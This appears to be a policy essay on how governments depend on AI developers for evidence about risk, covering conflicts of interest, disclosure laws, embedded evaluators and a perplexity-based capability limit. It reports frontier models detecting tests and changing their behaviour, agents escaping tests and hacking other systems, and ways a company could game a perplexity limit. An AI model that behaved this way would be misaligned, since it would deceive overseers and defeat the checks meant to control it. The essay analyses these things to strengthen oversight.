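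*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors in recent decades. Leading the Future's donors have not behaved as if they wanted strict regulation. The paper also considers other groups at least as likely as technology companies to influence an AI regulator, including lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies that AI could put out of business.

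Critics usually accuse the leading AI companies of wanting regulation because it would secure their dominance, but President Trump suggests nearly the opposite. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The two accusations conflict, because a rule cannot both bankrupt these companies and secure their dominance. Trump meant his question as a reason for suspicion, but if he is right that regulation would bankrupt the companies, their leaders are arguing against their own interests, which makes their warnings more credible.

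### How expert claims become partisan

An expert with no financial interest can still lose the trust of half the public if the subject becomes a party issue. Most voters don't have time to evaluate a scientific claim, so they usually go by what politicians they like think of it. Once the parties have taken sides, voters start to judge scientists by which party they seem to help.

Experiments support both steps. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope asked Republicans about policies on which Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions at different times. Respondents became more likely to support whichever position they were told he favored.

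In *Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise during COVID-19* (2023), Floyd Zhang tested how the scientific journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden in 2020 affected trust in the journal and in scientists. Zhang surveyed more than 4,000 Americans, telling some about the endorsement and the others about the journal's new visual design. Trump supporters who learned of the endorsement trusted *Nature* much less and were 38 percent less likely to request its articles on vaccines. They also trusted scientists in general somewhat less. The endorsement hardly changed Biden supporters' opinions.

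Trust can fall quickly outside experiments too. In April 2020, 85 percent of Republicans told Pew they had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. By October 2024, after the disputes over lockdowns and vaccines, 66 percent did. The figure for Democrats stayed close to 90 percent.

### Whether AI risk has become partisan

On September 14, 2026, Trump gave American voters a strong cue when he wrote that AI "destroying Humanity" was a hoax and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that Trump put the warnings in the same category as climate change, his impeachments and the investigation of his ties to Russia. His adviser David Sacks had already described a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reports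 that senior administration figures also targeted effective altruism that week.

Some of the campaign against AI safety advocates came from people with interests of their own. Tyler Johnston, who founded an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project, collected more than 10,000 posts from dozens of accounts that attacked these advocates. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), he found that many of the most active accounts had ties to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz or political groups such as Leading the Future. These accounts called advocates "woke" or members of a doomer cult, and attacked METR, which tests frontier models. Johnston looked for accounts promoting this message, so his data can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. He also found active critics with no known ties to the industry, including a few on the left, and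 acknowledges that safety groups are well funded themselves.

Republican voters had not followed Trump's lead on AI, at least at first. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters taken on September 15 and 16, 80 percent of Democrats and 73 percent of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. Among Republicans, 77 percent approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40 percent approved of his handling of AI policy, and 42 percent were not sure.

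Two days is very little time for Trump's posts to shift opinion, but the AP-NORC poll began ten days after them and found much the same thing. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that worries about AI crossed party lines and that 67 percent of adults disapproved of Trump's performance on the issue. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small edge on AI, while AP-NORC found almost none. The super PACs have not divided along party lines either, since each network runs one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans.

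Leaders have therefore politicized AI risk more than voters have. But the polls asked about priorities and politicians. They did not ask about trust in AI researchers, which Zhang found was damaged. A repeated cue would also be most likely to sway the many Republicans who were unsure about Trump's AI policy. Researchers could reduce the danger by refusing to endorse candidates, even those who share their concerns.

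### Leaving or staying

*A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints a statement by Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He wanted labs to agree on a slower pace and said that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models.

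*Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026) reports that Coxon left two months before his shares would have vested. This makes it hard to accuse him of hyping the company's products, and is evidence that he means what he says. It is not evidence that he is right, and his work as a pretraining researcher gives him no special knowledge of whether governments could enforce a ban. Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter, suggests in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that news of the resignation spread so far because people are drawn to frightening news and a year of alarming events had prepared them for it. Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings and attracted much less attention.

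More unusually, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's personal estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, and his admission that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Amodei said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Coxon and Hubinger seem to disagree less about the danger than about whether a worried person does more good inside the company or outside it.

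A month later Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, urged researchers to follow Coxon. He conceded that staff have a real reason to stay, because they have far more information and resources than the public. But he thought safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also wrote that for years he had played down warnings about AI because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. If he is right about himself, cutting researchers' financial ties to companies would remove only some of their bias.

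The case for staying is stronger than Bengio allows in one respect. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers are very worried about catastrophe. If half of those 40 leave, the worried share of the remaining staff falls to 20 out of 80, or 25 percent. Officials who then ask the staff about a new model will hear a more relaxed answer, although the model is no safer. The departures would still be worthwhile if they slowed the company down or gave regulators expertise they lacked. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team shortly before Coxon resigned, took a job that might help provide that expertise. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) says he was joining METR to show that independent checks on the companies are possible.

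Bengio has interests too. He told researchers that the nonprofit LawZero needed people like them, and Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work. He also chairs two of the expert panels that advise governments on AI risk. A nonprofit that needs staff and grants warrants the same skepticism as a company that needs investors, though none of this makes his argument wrong.

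### What evidence there is for remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy for conflicts of interest, but it can backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were too high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose this incentive. The people they advised discounted the advice after disclosure, but not by enough, and their estimates were worse than those of people who weren't told about the conflict. Advisers may have felt that disclosure gave them permission to exaggerate.

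Disclosure still helps journalists and rival experts, who have time to check an adviser's claims, but only if people comply. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites Sledge's finding that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog says this broke federal disclosure rules.

There is better evidence that the source of research money matters. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Andreas Lundh and colleagues, 2017) combined studies of drug and medical device research and found that manufacturer-sponsored studies were about a third more likely than others to reach favorable conclusions. Ordinary measures of quality did not explain the difference. Public money for AI research should therefore reduce this kind of bias, but it makes researchers dependent on government, and a government that regards AI risk as a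 hoax can stop paying. A researcher with grants from several governments and foundations would be harder to pressure than one who relies on a single source.

Governments could also choose panels with a mix of interests instead of trying to find experts with none. In *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014), Genevieve Pham-Kanter studied 15 years of votes by the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration on medicines. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for approval about 63 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for members with no ties. Members with ties to several competing companies showed no such bias. For a panel on a new OpenAI model, this suggests that someone who has consulted for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may be a safer choice than someone who has worked only with OpenAI.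 Choosing that person would not help with a bias that all the companies share, such as a preference for building superintelligence.

Adversarial review addresses shared biases by having people with opposite views examine each other's reasoning. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023 with 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics, who spent eight weeks trying to work out why they disagreed. At the end, the median worried participant still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 20 percent, and the median skeptic at about 0.1 percent. The exercise did not produce a number that a regulator could use, but it identified events that would change people's minds, such as a finding that AI systems could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help. A legislature could ask each side to name such events in advance, so that officials would know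 which evidence to look for, regardless of who was paying the experts.

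## What regulators can know without the developers

Officials who know which evidence to look for still have to get it. If an AI system learned to copy itself and acquire resources without human help, its developer would probably notice before any government did, and could then decide whom to tell and when.

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that people can reasonably believe what they cannot check if they have good reason to think somebody else has checked it. Patients do this when they trust a radiologist, but they can also ask a second radiologist, and radiologists have a long track record. Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), counted other experts' opinions and an expert's track record among the few things that help a novice decide whom to believe. Regulators may be unable to get a second opinion on an unreleased AI model, because nobody outside the company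 has seen it.

### Hidden facts, missing skill and borrowed yardsticks

A regulator may lack facts, the skill to interpret them, or a standard of its own to judge them by.

The developer knows what data it used, which models it has not released, what its agents have done inside the company and which tests it ran. Selective reporting can mislead a regulator even if every reported result is true. Suppose 5 percent of models are dangerous, and a safety test passes 30 percent of dangerous models and 90 percent of safe ones. If the developer runs the test once and the model passes, the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 5 percent to about 1.7 percent. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the best result, a dangerous model has an 83 percent chance of passing at least once, assuming the runs are independent. A reported pass then lowers the chance of danger only to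 4.2 percent. A regulator who doesn't know how many tests the developer ran cannot tell these cases apart.

A regulator can't infer anything from a company's silence about a test it has never heard of, so it can't count on the voluntary disclosure that some economists would expect. Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that if buyers know a seller has certain information, and can verify it once they see it, they will take silence as bad news, so nearly every seller does better by disclosing it.

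Even a government that obtained a frontier model's training records would need people who had trained such a model to interpret them, and AI companies employ most of those people. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost 2026) contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. COMPAS is opaque because its maker keeps it secret. If a court ordered disclosure, any competent statistician could assess it. Recent frontier models can detect a test and change their behavior. Full access to their files does not solve that problem, and even the developer may not know how they behave outside tests.

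Even a company that shares everything can choose what counts as safe. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a dispute over OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI wrote in a model's safety report that it was activating the relevant safeguards, but acknowledged later in the report that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard. It argued that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside critics found the wording clear, but no independent body could settle the question before the model shipped.

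### What companies must disclose

Companies publish a great deal voluntarily. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, for example, estimates how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. But Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission about Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

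California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act take away some of that choice.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Providers of models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations |
| What the public sees | A safety framework and a report on each new model, with redactions | A summary of the training data |
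| What officials see | Summaries of the risks from models in internal use, and incident reports, usually within 15 days | Technical documents on request, and reports of serious incidents |
| Power to examine a model | None | The Commission can test it or appoint experts to do so |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion.

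SB 53 also penalizes a large developer for breaking its own published framework, but the developer decides what to promise in it. Anthropic keeps one framework for complying with SB 53 and a separate, voluntary policy that can go further. The law's definition of a critical safety incident also leaves a gap, because most categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophic harm. An agent that escaped from a test and hacked another company might not count unless it had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

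The European Commission has had much stronger powers since August 2, 2026, including access to a model's source code, but it still has to learn that something is worth investigating. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had themselves disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts such tests beyond the Commission's reach, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, some of the most revealing events in a model's development would happen before the Commission's powers begin.

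### Government testers and an unpublished framework

Government institutes also test models before release, but only if the developers agree. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that in May, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving early access to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center.

The companies decide how much the testers see. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Britain's AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of an Anthropic model. Outside testers of Anthropic's models worked through an API, an interface for sending requests to a model and receiving its answers. Anthropic set the API not to store these exchanges, so that the company could not study the tests. OpenAI says it gave outside groups early versions of GPT-5. But an early version can differ from the one customers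 get, and an API does not show how the company trained the model.

The US government's framework for testing models might show whether officials have asked for enough access, but they have kept it secret. In August the White House said it was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) described complaints from smaller developers, who may have to follow rules that their larger rivals know more about.

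The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the Trump administration's AI testing framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials withheld all 60 pages they had found, including the seven-page framework.

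Some secrecy is reasonable, since a developer that knew the exact tests could train a model to pass them. But Protect Democracy had also asked for records identifying the framework's legal authority, which seem unlikely to help a hacker. Voters currently cannot check the officials they depend on or the companies those officials depend on.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators in September could reveal much more. Amodei wants evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people from METR were working in Anthropic's offices by October. Evaluators there could find out how many times the company had run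 a test, which they could not learn through an API.

Anthropic picks its evaluators, though. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company also pays at least one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they evaluate and that METR will publish its results. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

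Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, as METR acknowledges. It also has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The government supervisors who work inside banks, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are therefore a poor match, because a bank cannot dismiss them. But Gyges underrates the value of publication. OpenAI and Anthropic both brought in METR to review their agents' hacking incidents (Fortune, 2026), and a company that expelled METR now would attract suspicion. In November Amodei proposed writing embedded evaluators into law, which could remove the company's power to revoke their access.

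An experiment in India suggests that auditors report more truthfully when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. Factories in Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. AI companies could pay into a similar fund and let a government choose evaluators at random from a list of qualified organizations. But so few organizations are qualified that the government might often draw the same one.

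### A speed limit measured by perplexity

In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits on how capable AI models may become, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Developers would not cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. One of his proposed measures is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from huge amounts of writing. For a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words),

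log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>,

where *p*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would score about 0.69, and better models score lower.

Outsiders rarely see AI developers' perplexity figures. Pachocki published OpenAI's in a passage quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), even though they would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

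Loss per token is hard to compare across companies because their models can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two equally good models have the same total loss (the sum of −ln *p*) of 120 on a short passage. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 160, their losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) says that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a crude limit would stop Anthropic first. Testing the models on the same text and measuring loss per character would mostly fix this.

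Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praises perplexity as a research tool but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. First, it does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems through trial and reward. GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, had roughly the same pretraining score but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137, so the limit would have stopped the less capable model first. These figures appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, which also gives Kaplan's other two objections: a company could easily make its perplexity look worse, and a limit on pretraining would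 push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) shows how easily a company could game such a limit. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to every token containing a Z. An auditor would notice that. A subtler company might take a model that would score 0.7 and train it to give a probability of one in a million to 2 percent of tokens that it would otherwise give a probability of one half. Its score would rise to about 0.96, but it would predict the other 98 percent as well as before. To catch this, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out abilities the company had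 hidden.

Larsen and his co-authors still favor a limit if a reasonable third party enforces it, but they note that Pachocki doesn't name one. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates from freely downloadable models that capabilities at a fixed perplexity have improved about half as fast as they have without a limit. The limit could therefore slow progress without stopping it, though he isn't sure that this would hold for the leading companies' models.

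Kaplan wants to add measures such as how capable a finished model is overall, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These seem closer to what a regulator should care about, but the capability scores in his argument come from Anthropic's own index. A government choosing between the two proposals would mostly compare one developer's measurements with another's.

### Weaknesses in encryption

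Governments can depend on developers even in a field where governments have deep expertise of their own. The US National Security Agency (NSA) employs some of the world's best codebreakers, but in late 2026 the US government learned of weaknesses in cryptography from the companies whose models had found them. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research, but the statement did not announce a pause.

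Government cryptographers could presumably assess the findings once they had them, so they mainly lacked access to the facts. Anthropic's separate, published work on lattice cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, gave outsiders much more to examine. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the main result did not break the new US standards. Mathematicians can check a published proof without trusting the company that released it, but nobody can similarly verify that a company has reported every weakness its models found. The public also cannot examine findings that are kept secret for good reasons.

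### Self-assessment in banking and aviation

Basel II, an international agreement on bank regulation from 2004, let large banks use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers were to default. The safer a loan looked, the less capital the bank had to hold against it, so a model that underestimated risk saved the bank money. In simplified form, a €100 million loan required €8 million of capital at a risk weight of 100 percent and €4 million at 50 percent.

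Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig examined the results in Germany in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022). Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, which let the economists compare loans under the banks' own models with loans still under the old rules. The models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Loans made under the models defaulted more often but carried lower risk weights. Banks also charged higher interest on them, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than their models indicated.

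Supervisors had access to the banks' models and had approved them, so access alone was not enough protection. In 2017 regulators agreed on a cruder safeguard. A bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 percent of the figure the standard rules would give, however optimistic its own models are. An AI regulator could likewise require a few fixed tests that a company's own analysis cannot override.

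Aviation shows what can happen when a regulator does not learn of a change in a product. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some of a manufacturer's employees certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, and admitted in a 2021 settlement that two employees had misled the FAA about the change. Prosecutors charged only one of them, and a jury acquitted him. A House committee found that Boeing had also not told the FAA about a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake. The pilot called the result catastrophic. Two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people.

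The committee also obtained a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did the FAA's work, in which 39 percent of respondents perceived undue pressure. METR's staff do not work for Anthropic, which should protect them somewhat from such pressure, but they too depend on the company for their desks and access.

### Why governments rely on developers anyway

Delegation in aviation has a good record to weigh against the 737 MAX. From the spring of 2009 to the end of 2018, accidents on scheduled US airlines killed one passenger, even though manufacturers' staff had long done much of the certification work. If the FAA had tried to check every part itself, it would have needed far more engineers and might have checked many parts less well.

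AI companies can make a similar case about their engineers' skill and about speed, since legislators took more than three years to agree on the AI Act. Each additional office that holds a model's files also gives spies another place to steal them. This risk is a good reason to limit publication, but it hardly justifies stopping vetted officials from inspecting the files in a secure room at the company.

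Strict rules may discourage companies from looking for problems. If a developer expects a large fine whenever it reports an escaped agent, it has a reason to monitor its agents less closely. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report safety problems to NASA instead of the FAA, and they usually avoid a penalty for a violation that was accidental and not criminal. An AI law could similarly reduce fines for developers that report incidents promptly and raise them for those that conceal them.

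### Ways to reduce the dependence

Whistleblowers can reveal facts that a regulator would not think to ask for. SB 53 specifically protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who found a problem by accident might have to rely on other laws, and an embedded evaluator from another organization probably would not qualify.

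Registering tests in advance would make selective reporting much harder. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, compared drug companies' trial records at the American Food and Drug Administration with the results published in medical journals. The agency had judged 38 of 74 trials positive (51 percent), but 94 percent of the published trials appeared positive, because companies and researchers had left many failures unpublished and presented others as successes. The agency knew better than doctors did because companies were legally required to give it the complete record.

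Public computing power would let officials repeat a company's tests and design their own. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer has about 5,400 advanced chips, enough to test a model thoroughly but far too few to train a frontier one. But the chips are of little use without access to the model and people who can run the tests.

Resident inspectors at AI companies would give regulators access and let them build skill by watching developers work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s. Plant owners cover most of the commission's budget through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose or dismiss its inspectors. Working so closely with a company can make inspectors reluctant to challenge it. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim concluded that its supervisors had been too deferential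 to banks. Regular rotation helps, but it leaves inspectors less time to learn how a company works.

Regulators need to know less about the risks if they rely on liability. Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that lawsuits work better than safety rules when companies know more about the risks than officials do, because a company that expects to pay for harm will use its private knowledge to prevent it. But he argued that rules work better when a company could not pay for the harm it might cause. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion and the company is worth $1 trillion, the company could pay for at most a tenth of the harm, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the disaster. Liability is therefore useful for ordinary accidents but cannot replace inspection for extinction risks.

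### What dependence does to authority

An expert agency claims authority partly because it knows more than voters. If it can only repeat a developer's estimate, people who defer to the agency are deferring to the developer. Suppose Congress orders the agency to halt any model with more than a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. If the true chance is 4 percent but the developer reports 0.5 percent, the agency, relying on that figure, will follow the law exactly and still allow the model.

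Congress has lost control in that example too, although it chose the threshold. A citizens' panel could lose control in the same way if its briefing relied on the company's tests, and people cannot give informed consent to a risk that the company has understated. Still, a legislature's right to decide does not depend on knowing more than everyone else, so ignorance does more harm to the results of its decisions than to its right to make them. It can also reduce its ignorance by funding inspectors and compelling companies to answer questions. Congress could require developers to register their tests and admit inspectors even if its members had not yet agreed on how dangerous AI is.
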